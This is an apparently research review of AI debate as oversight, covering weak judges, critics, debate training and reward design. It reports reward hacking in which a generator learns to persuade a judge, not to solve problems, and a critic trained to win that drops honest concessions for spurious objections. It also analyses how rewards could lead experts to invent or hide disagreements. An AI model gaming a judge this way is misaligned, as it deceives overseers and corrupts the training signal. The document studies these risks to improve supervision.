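Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. With the Gemini pair, for example, mistaken acceptances fell from 18.3% of all verdicts to 8.3%. Extra advocacy didn't have this effect. When judges heard two independent consultants, each defending its own solution, macro-F1 barely changed for the larger Qwen pair and fell significantly for the smaller one.

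A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that macro-F1 rewards a judge merely for saying yes and no about equally often. The objection is sound in principle, but the effect is small here. If half the solutions are right, a judge who guesses and accepts 50% of them gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who guesses and accepts 90% gets about 0.40. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge accepted 79.0% of solutions after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Guessing at those rates would produce a difference of about one point, but the observed difference was 14. Plain accuracy also rose in all three successful pairings, by 7.6 to 10.9 points.

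The same commenter called the design a "scaffolded grader" instead of an adversarial debate, because nothing makes the critic oppose the proposer. That description is fair, and the critic's freedom to agree is the experiment's most interesting feature for anyone studying how much sincere positions help a judge.

### What a free objection is worth

When a critic is free to agree, the judge can learn something from whether it objects, even before reading its reasons. An objection alone carries no information if the critic has been told to attack every solution, because it objects to all of them. According to the published counts, 26% of the proposer's solutions in the larger Qwen pair were wrong. The critic objected to 73% of the wrong solutions and only 5% of the right ones, so 85% of the solutions it objected to were wrong. That share was 97% for the Gemini pair and 67% for the smaller Qwen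 pair.

This may explain why rebuttals added almost nothing. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The critic had already provided its useful signal before the speeches began. Elasky and colleagues didn't test the critic's verdict without its reasons, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

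Belief-consistent debate uses this signal differently. Adhikari and Lapata's two experts also choose their positions freely, and their disagreement is a sign that at least one of them is wrong. But the procedure selects only questions on which they disagree, so every debate the judge sees carries the same sign. Neither expert's position is more surprising than the other's, and the judge has to rely on the arguments. The best evidence for free choice therefore supports letting experts choose their verdict on someone else's answer. It applies only partly to a contest between two people's answers, or two models'.

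### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues argue that results differed between their pairings depending on whether the critic gave the judge a usable advantage. For this, the critic must tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can from the solution alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them.

| Experts and judge | Judge's accuracy from the solution alone | Critic's accuracy | Judge did its own checking, consultancy | Judge did its own checking, debate |
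|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 63% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 91% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 78% | 89% | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 83% | 80% | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 75% | 76% | 67% | 53% |

Where debate helped, the critic was 11 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the judge alone. Where it failed, the critic was about as accurate as the judge or slightly less so, and the judge checked less when it had a critic to listen to. Checking fell further, to 16% for gpt-oss and 25% for the small Qwen judge, when the judge had only the critic's opening to read.

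Two transcripts show the difference. In one, the task was to build a tree (a branching diagram of connected points) whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals below a minimum, but it set that minimum too low. When the Qwen judge saw only the program, it checked the program against the sample inputs from the problem statement and accepted it. After the critic argued that the minimum was wrong, the judge worked out that a tree with three points needs a total of at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, tried an input that neither expert had used, and rejected the program.

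In the other case, the critic correctly told the gpt-oss judge that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge drew up a table of test cases, credited the program with a special rule for zero that it didn't contain, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The verification rates need some caution because they rest on labels that Claude Opus assigned by reading transcripts. Nobody compared those labels with a person's, and the rates cover only correct verdicts. Five pairings is also a very small sample. Both parts of the explanation held or failed together in all five, so the data can't show whether a judge with a good critic would still benefit if it didn't check.

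When Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems, debate beat consultancy in five of eight pairings. The gpt-oss pair, which had gained nothing from debate on code, gained 6.4 points. But its judge scored 0.746 after debate and 0.750 when it saw only the solution. The proposer's defense had misled the judge, and the critic only brought its accuracy back to about where it was without speeches. A supervisor should therefore compare debate with the judge's unaided verdict as well as with consultancy.

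### Is the judge contributing anything?

A judge can improve a lot by copying a critic that is better than it. In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic ended up within three points of the critic's macro-F1. Elasky and colleagues also measured recall, the share of solutions of a given kind that the judge labels correctly. For the larger Qwen pair, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. They conclude that the judges are probably largely accepting the critic's verdicts without checking them, despite instructions to verify everything themselves.

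That seems inconsistent with the 98% verification rate for the same pair. Both can be true if the judge goes through the steps of checking but lets the critic decide what to check. Questions the critic gets wrong are also likely to be hard for the judge, so some of the drop would occur even if the judge ignored the critic.

Two further tests with the larger Qwen pair support the suspicion. Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge with a model as large as the experts, and separately removed the prompt's instructions to distrust the proposer's defense and to work through a test case. Across the four combinations of judge and prompt, scores ranged from 0.833 to 0.847 after debate and from 0.692 to 0.820 after consultancy. With the larger judge and the simpler prompt, debate led by only 1.9 points, which could be chance. Debate brought every version of the judge up to roughly the critic's level,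 so it helped more when the judge had started further below that level.

A judge that copies a good critic is useful for labeling solutions. It is less reassuring as supervision, because the supervisor could have skipped the judge and asked the critic directly. A judge improves supervision when it catches the critic's mistakes or lies, and this experiment provides little evidence that it does.

### When both experts are wrong

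An earlier experiment resembles belief-consistent debate more closely. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako had two experts each write a solution and defend it against the other. The judge could accept both, one or neither. They made 16 comparisons between debate and consultancy, including some with a single proposer and a critic. Debate did worse in 11 and better in one. Showing the judge the solutions without speeches worked about as well as, or better than, either format.

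The worst results came when neither expert had a correct solution. On programming tasks with GPT-5-mini as the experts and GPT-5-nano as the judge, the judge was right in 62% of these cases after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when two experts confidently answer each other's objections, the judge concludes that one of them must be right.

Elasky and colleagues later attributed the surge in mistaken acceptances to faulty tests and ambiguous task descriptions. If a faulty test fails a good program, a judge who correctly accepts the program is marked wrong. It is unclear how much of the gap this explains. Early in their later work, they also gave up debates between two proposers because experts have no incentive to engage with each other if the judge scores each solution separately.

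The danger is real in Adhikari and Lapata's design, where both experts were wrong in roughly one debate in six. Telling the judge how often this happens would be an easy precaution.

### A judge who can't see the problem

The critic will almost always know more than a judge who can't see the evidence, so the requirement of a better critic seems easy to meet, though only because a blind judge sets a very low standard. The critic also has to improve on the better expert's own answers.

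On MME's yes-or-no questions, Qwen2.5-VL is right 82.9% of the time and LLaVA-OneVision about 75%. Suppose Qwen2.5-VL is the proposer and LLaVA-OneVision is a critic that objects whenever it would have answered differently. A judge that always follows the critic ends up with LLaVA-OneVision's answers, and is about eight points less accurate than if it had accepted the proposer's. The critics did much better than this on code and puzzles because a model can often recognize a bad solution to a problem it couldn't have solved. There is little reason to expect that advantage on a yes-or-no question about a picture, where checking an answer and giving one are the same task.

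The requirement that the judge check the critic's claims is even harder to meet. The Qwen judge could trace a program line by line, but a judge who has never seen the photograph can test only whether an expert's account is internally consistent. By the standard Elasky and colleagues apply to their transcripts, most of what a blind judge does would count as weighing testimony.

This doesn't prove that debate must fail for a blind judge, because all the judges in that study could see the whole task. The weaker judges had the means to check and didn't use them, whereas a blind judge has no such means. Blindness may even increase the possible gain from debate, because a judge that starts near chance has more room to improve. The hidden-text experiments suggest this, although their judge could rely on verified quotations. Adhikari and Lapata's judge sees neither the problem nor any certified evidence,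 so neither set of results predicts how it will behave.

### People did better than models

The human judges in the study by Carro and colleagues provide some evidence about this middle case. They read debates about obscure scientific and technical developments, without verified quotations and without expertise in the field. The experimenters assigned the sides, with a rule to keep the debaters from converging, and balanced the judges so that about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The models in this table had no belief imposed on them:

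| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. When the experimenters instructed models to hold a true or false belief about the topic, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 hardly changed.

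Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The models' training data probably included the relevant facts, which the human judges hadn't encountered. This is encouraging for a blind judge, as is the human judges' improvement without certified evidence. But their final accuracy was still only 7.6 points above a coin flip. Their accuracy rose by 16 points, but it started ten points below the consultancy group's, so the rise probably overstates the advantage of debate.

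After a debate, people's more confident answers were more often right. People who had read a debate, including those who went on to discuss it in groups, answered correctly 61.3% of the time. For answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, the figure was 74.0%. A supervisor who can leave some questions open could therefore accept only the confident answers.

The smallest judges did badly in all three studies that included them. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell to chance, Qwen3-4B gained nothing on code, and Kenton and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Gemma judge did no better after debate than when it answered alone. Adhikari and Lapata's judge is several times larger than these. But size doesn't reliably predict how well a judge will do, since Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy and gpt-oss-20B stopped checking.

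### A test to run beforehand

Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before anyone relies on debate: does the critic beat the judge, and will the judge verify what the critic says? For a blind judge and two experts who defend their own answers, the audit needs some changes. The supervisor should take about 400 questions with known answers, similar to the ones the debate is for, on which the experts disagree. Then:

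1. **Measure the starting point.** Give the judge the question, both answers and both image descriptions, but no arguments. Record how often it is right, and how often the better expert is right.
2. **Add the opening arguments, then the rebuttals.** The judge's accuracy should rise above both figures from step 1. If the rebuttals don't raise it further, leave them out.
3. **Test whether the judge checks accusations.** Find debates in which one expert correctly points out a flaw that the judge can verify from the text, such as a contradiction or a wrong sum. Make a second version in which the flaw is gone but the accusation remains. A judge who checks will side with the accuser much less often in the second version. One who treats accusations as testimony will rule the same way in both.
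4. **Compare the judge with the better expert, question by question.** Count the expert's mistakes that the judge corrects and the expert's right answers that it overturns.

The last step shows whether the judge is contributing anything. Suppose the better expert is right on a share k of these questions. The judge accepts its right answers with probability h and reaches the right answer with probability m when the expert is wrong. The judge improves on the expert only if

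(1 − k)m > k(1 − h)

If the expert is right 70% of the time and the judge overturns one in ten of its right answers, the judge has to correct about 23% of the expert's mistakes to match the expert's accuracy.

With 400 questions, the comparison in step 2 is precise to within about four and a half percentage points if the arguments change one verdict in five. That is enough to detect gains as large as those in the successful pairings, but not a gain as small as the 0.6 points from adding an opponent when Adhikari and Lapata's judge was already consulting Qwen2.5-VL.

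A judge that passes step 2 but fails step 3 is gaining from something other than scrutiny, perhaps the more accurate expert's more convincing style. It may do well until a less accurate expert learns to write the same way. A judge that fails step 2 needs something it can check, such as a verified crop of the image showing the disputed detail, before more debate.

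## Training on the verdicts, and what happens when winning is rewarded

A supervisor can train a model on the judge's verdict, using it either as a worked answer to imitate or as a reward that makes the winner's behavior more likely. Adhikari and Lapata use their verdicts as worked answers and leave rewards to future work, so their experts are not trained to win debates.

### From verdict to worked answer

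The text-only model that judges the debates also writes the worked answers. It receives the question, both answers, both image descriptions and the judgment, and then works through four steps:

1. List the premises behind the judge's answer.
2. List the observations in the two descriptions that bear on that answer.
3. Keep the premises and observations that explain the answer.
4. Write an explanation as if it could see the image, without mentioning the debaters, their descriptions or the judgment.

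This condenses a judgment of about 740 tokens into a worked answer of about 110. In the worked answer for the umbrella case, the black umbrella partly hides the blue one because of the angle. It reads like an eyewitness report, with no hint that two experts disagreed. Adhikari and Lapata chose belief-consistent debate to avoid role-playing, yet a model that can't see writes their training data in the role of one that can.

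They paired each worked answer with its question and image and fine-tuned four models to produce the text. The method, LoRA, leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. The models learned from two benchmarks at a time and took the test on the third. Before the MME test, for instance, they trained on 4,601 worked answers from MMMU and MathVista. The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, before and after training on debate verdicts:

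| Model | MMMU | MME | MathVista | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 33.5 → 36.6 | 69.1 → 75.4 | 33.7 → 44.4 | 56.0 → 62.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 46.4 → 49.4 | 74.6 → 85.4 | 68.5 → 70.2 | 67.4 → 75.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 44.5 → 51.1 | 77.5 → 87.8 | 56.7 → 53.0 | 67.1 → 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 46.6 → 51.9 | 82.9 → 87.4 | 70.3 → 71.5 | 73.0 → 77.2 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL did not take part in the debates, so the benefit isn't limited to the debaters. The last column somewhat overstates the gains, because MME supplies 63% of the questions and showed the largest gains for two of the models. If the three benchmarks counted equally, the gains would be 6.7, 5.2, 4.4 and 3.7 points, in the order of the table.

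Qwen2-VL's score on MathVista fell by 3.7 points, or about 20 questions out of 540, which could be chance. But after training on consultancy verdicts, the same model's score fell by 9.1 points and Qwen2.5-VL's fell by 11.8, so training on these worked answers can clearly make a model worse.

The answer format may be one cause. Adhikari and Lapata report in their preprint that a model trained on a mixture of MME and MathVista tended to learn yes-or-no answering and ignore multiple choice. In the published experiment, 58% of the worked answers used before the MathVista test came from MME's yes-or-no questions. The share was higher before the MMMU test, at 72%, yet all four models improved on that test.

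### Why wrong verdicts can still teach

About 40% of the verdicts behind this training data are wrong. This is less damaging than it sounds when a model is tested on a different benchmark, because it can't benefit from memorized right answers or be hurt much by memorized wrong ones. The model mostly carries over habits, such as which details to look for and how to present an answer.

Experiments with text also suggest that a model can learn from reasoning whose conclusion is wrong. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's reasoning can improve it even when every final answer is wrong. Many of the intermediate steps are still right, and the text resembles what the model would write itself. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 worked solutions scored 50.0% on a mathematics competition, compared with 43.3% for one trained only on the 421 that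 were correct. But the competition has only 30 problems, and removing the incorrect solutions also removed most of the long ones.

*Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025), by contrast, found that training only on reasoning with correct answers worked best. Training on the full set, which also included reasoning with wrong answers, worked less well but still beat the untrained model. Wrong examples may therefore be tolerable but not helpful.

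These results may not carry over to pictures. A long calculation that ends in the wrong number can contain many correct steps, but a worked answer based on a wrong verdict usually describes something the picture doesn't show. Training on such text could teach a model to invent details. Adhikari and Lapata don't measure whether their models invented details more often after training.

The umbrella example raises another doubt about whether the models learned to reason. It starts with "Yes" and then gives the explanation. A model that learns to write this way commits to an answer before giving any reasons, so the reasons can't help it choose.

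The consultancy results help show how much the accuracy of the verdicts mattered. Consultancy verdicts were right about 53% of the time, and debate verdicts about 59%.

| Model | Before training | After consultancy data | After debate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.0 | 50.4 | 62.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.4 | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 67.1 | 74.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 73.0 | 75.2 | 77.2 |

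LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL gained almost as much from the less accurate verdicts, which suggests that they learned mainly from something other than the answers. LLaVA-1.5, the weakest model, was much more sensitive to the verdicts' accuracy. But accuracy wasn't the only difference. Consultancy produced twice as many worked answers as debate, and it let the judge believe both consultants, in which case the same picture and question appear twice with opposite answers.

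Qwen2.5-VL's result supports the same conclusion. Holding debates on its disagreements would have raised its accuracy from 73% to about 75%, but after training it reached 77.2% without debate. A student that only copied the judge's verdicts would probably not have outperformed the debates.

Several other training sets would help to identify the cause:

- Worked answers for a randomly chosen side of each debate would show how much comes from the style of the text.
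- Worked answers for the correct option would show how much the wrong verdicts cost.
- Explanations by Qwen2.5-VL of its own answers would show whether the weaker models are simply learning from a better one.
- Questions on which the experts agree would supply more accurate answers without any debate, although the questions would be easier.
- Verdicts from assigned-side debates would show whether it matters that the experts believed what they argued.

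Adhikari and Lapata report none of these. Their results are good evidence that the worked answers improve models, but weak evidence that the improvement comes from the debates, let alone from the experts' sincerity.

### Using the verdict as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts that earned a high reward more likely. If the reward comes from a judge, the model adapts to that judge, including its mistakes. Elasky and colleagues point out that a judge who accepts a bad answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while one who rejects a good answer only withholds a reward.

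Google DeepMind researchers, some of whom had run the company's 2024 comparison of debate and consultancy, tested whether a critic can protect training from such mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used competition mathematics, where they could check the answers but kept them out of the training. One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both debaters:

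1. As the generator, it wrote a solution.
2. As the critic, it read the solution and wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. A weaker model, which did not learn during the experiment, read both texts and judged eight times whether the generator's final answer was correct.
4. The generator's reward was r, the share of the eight votes in its favor. The critic's reward was 1 − r.

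For example, if six votes favored the generator, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers compared this reward scheme with training the generator before the same judge without a critic, and with rewarding it for answers that were actually correct.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
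| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. This gain was only two points, and the researchers care more about what happened after the peak. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to persuade the judge instead of solving the problems, which is called reward hacking. Adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak. This stability is valuable because in real use nobody would have the correct answers to tell them when to stop training.

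Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient. If the judge accepts A right and B wrong solutions, and rejects C right and D wrong ones, the coefficient is

(AD − BC) / √((A + B)(A + C)(D + B)(D + C))

The judge's score is 1 if the judge is perfect and about 0 if it guesses. The score fell steadily when the generator trained with only the judge, and held up much longer when a critic also took part.

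Carro and colleagues found that debate barely helped most of the weaker models they used as judges, which made them wary of fully automated training. But their debaters weren't adapting to the judge. In training, a critic can be useful without improving the judge at first, as long as it keeps the judge from getting worse.

### The critic that stopped conceding

The default prompt told the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, explaining an error if the solution was wrong and confirming the solution if it was right. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so by late training.

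The reward explains why. Suppose, as an invented example, that the judge accepts a correct solution 95% of the time when the critic confirms it and 80% of the time when the critic objects. The critic then earns 0.05 on average for confirming the solution and 0.20 for objecting. The critic does better by objecting whenever that makes the judge even slightly less likely to accept the solution, whether or not the objection has merit.

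The researchers also tried a prompt that told the critic to present the strongest evidence against every solution. After training, critics behaved the same way with either prompt. They sometimes identified real gaps in the reasoning, but other objections were quibbles or relied on emphasis. Without a word limit, the critic learned to win almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers.

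Rewards overrode bad instructions as well as good ones. When the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers, it learned during training to ignore that instruction and solve the problems, because correct solutions were easier to defend. In both roles, the model learned to do whatever moved the judge's votes, so the same kind of reward made the generator more truthful and the critic less so.

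In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept the critic's behavior in principle. After training, they use only the generator's opening answer, not the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who makes the strongest possible case whatever the truth, and they write that it "may lie" without this meaning that the method has failed. They admit that the actual critic fell short of a good attorney, since its attempts to sway the judge were superficial.

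That defense is reasonable if the only aim is a better generator. But the generator and the critic were the same model with different prompts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton themselves worry that a model rewarded for bad behavior on some tasks may behave badly more generally. That worry should also apply to a model rewarded for objecting to solutions it could have recognized as correct. Giving the critic its own copy of the model would reduce this risk but take twice the memory.

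The critic may also become a bigger problem when the judge is weaker. When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning and limited it to 50 words, the critic relied mostly on unfounded claims, and the judge often believed them. A rebuttal by the generator brought accuracy close to the level reached with the normal judge. Kenton and colleagues also mention a similar concurrent experiment in which the generator became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. They think the results may differ partly because that experiment used easier problems, which the starting model had nearly mastered.

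Both experiments gave the judge the full problem, which a blind judge doesn't have. Kenton and colleagues also found signs that tricks for persuading a judge carry over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill does. For example, a habit of adding vivid detail could help persuade a judge about almost any picture.

### How a reward can undo belief-consistency

The belief-consistency rule determines which expert defends which answer, but not how the expert chose that answer. Experts rewarded for winning have a reason to give the answer this judge is most likely to accept, even if they don't believe it. They can do this in every debate and still follow the rule.

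A reward can also corrupt the disagreement set. Nobody wins when two experts agree, so the supervisor has to choose a reward for agreement. Let a win earn 1, a loss 0 and agreement v. Suppose an expert knows the right answer to a yes-or-no question and can predict the other expert's answer, and the judge picks the right answer with probability j.

If the other expert is right, honest agreement pays v, and inventing a disagreement pays 1 − j on average. If the other expert is wrong, honest disagreement pays j, and going along pays v. Honesty is the better choice in both cases only if

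1 − j < v < j

If the judge is right 59% of the time, the reward for agreeing has to be between 0.41 and 0.59. If it is lower, the experts gain by inventing disputes, and if it is higher, they gain by hiding real ones. For an expert who is only 80% sure of its answer, the range narrows to between about 0.45 and 0.55. If the judge does no better than chance, no reward for agreeing makes honesty the better choice both when the experts agree and when they disagree.

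Even a well-chosen reward favors answers the expert believes only on average. An expert that can tell when the judge leans toward a wrong answer will still gain by giving that answer. The supervisor can't rely on belief-consistency to compensate for a poor judge, because when experts are rewarded for winning, only a good judge keeps them consistent with their beliefs.

### Rewards that might keep experts sincere

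Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with the proposer. They never trained models this way, but their rule suggests rewarding a critic whenever the judge's verdict matches its position. This would remove the penalty for confirming a correct solution. It could also create the opposite problem, as a continuation of the invented example shows:

| | Judge accepts the solution | Critic's reward if it wins only when the generator loses | Critic's reward if it wins when the verdict matches its position |
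|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution, critic confirms | 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Correct solution, critic objects | 80% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Wrong solution, critic confirms | 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Wrong solution, critic objects | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With this judge, a critic rewarded only when the generator loses should object to every solution, while a critic rewarded for matching the verdict should confirm every solution. Rewarding a match would encourage honesty only if the judge rejected more than 90% of the wrong solutions after an objection.

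In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues allowed draws, which let a critic decline to attack a correct solution without losing. The generator did no better than with the judge alone, or did worse. They don't say how much reward a draw earned, so the result doesn't rule out every version of the idea, but it is discouraging.

The supervisor could also leave the critic untrained, so that no reward would teach it to stop conceding. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found some support for this approach without training any models. Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 programming, proof and puzzle problems, and 50 critiques of each solution. They then imitated training by selecting the texts that did best before a weaker judge. On programming and proofs, selecting solutions without a critic raised the judge's approval but made the solutions less accurate,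 and adding a critic countered this. Selecting stronger critiques as well made no measurable difference to accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues got a less favorable result from real training, where critics that didn't learn gave no improvement over the judge alone. The two findings can both be right, because selecting among 50 existing solutions puts limited pressure on a critic, while a generator in long training can discover new ways to get past a critic that never changes. Arcadia Alignment's researchers acknowledge that training the critic might then start to help.

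If the supervisor knows the answers to some questions, the reward can depend on the truth. Kenton and colleagues tested two such rewards on a critic that assessed solutions from a fixed generator. A critic rewarded for correctly labeling solutions as right or wrong learned to do it well. One rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. A supervisor could therefore train the critic's position on known answers and leave its arguments unrewarded, but this would work only if the skill carried over to harder questions.

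Experts could also state probabilities instead of picking a side. The Brier score penalizes a stated probability p by (y − p)², where y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If an expert believes the claim with probability q, its expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest when p = q. The expert does best by reporting exactly what it believes. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used this score in debates where one player broke a claim into parts and the other estimated how likely each part was to be true. Training still collapsed into uninformative answers or into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses. They attribute this to a mismatch between what the rules reward in theory and what training can learn. But their models had only a billion parameters and had to deal with stories thousands of words long, so the test says little about stronger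 experts.

In its basic form, peer prediction scores a participant by how well its answer helps to predict what others say, so it doesn't need known answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model that had been deliberately trained to be less truthful. Training on the new reward restored most of the lost truthfulness, even though a model with only 0.135 billion parameters calculated the reward, which is promising for weak supervisors. Peer prediction probably has the same weakness as the disagreement set, since experts that share a mistake will predict one another well.

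A more modest approach is to reward only the speeches. Kenton and colleagues train one turn at a time and treat the earlier turns as fixed, so a supervisor could use their method but never train the turn in which an expert gives its answer. The expert would then learn to argue better without being directly rewarded for choosing a popular answer. Its answers could still shift, because the same model produces the answers and the speeches.

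To detect a shift, the supervisor should regularly ask each expert the same questions twice, once with no mention of a debate and once as the opening of one. If the two sets of answers increasingly differ during training, the expert has started choosing answers to win over the judge. If both sets change in the same way and become less accurate on questions with known answers, training has changed what the expert says even when nobody is judging.
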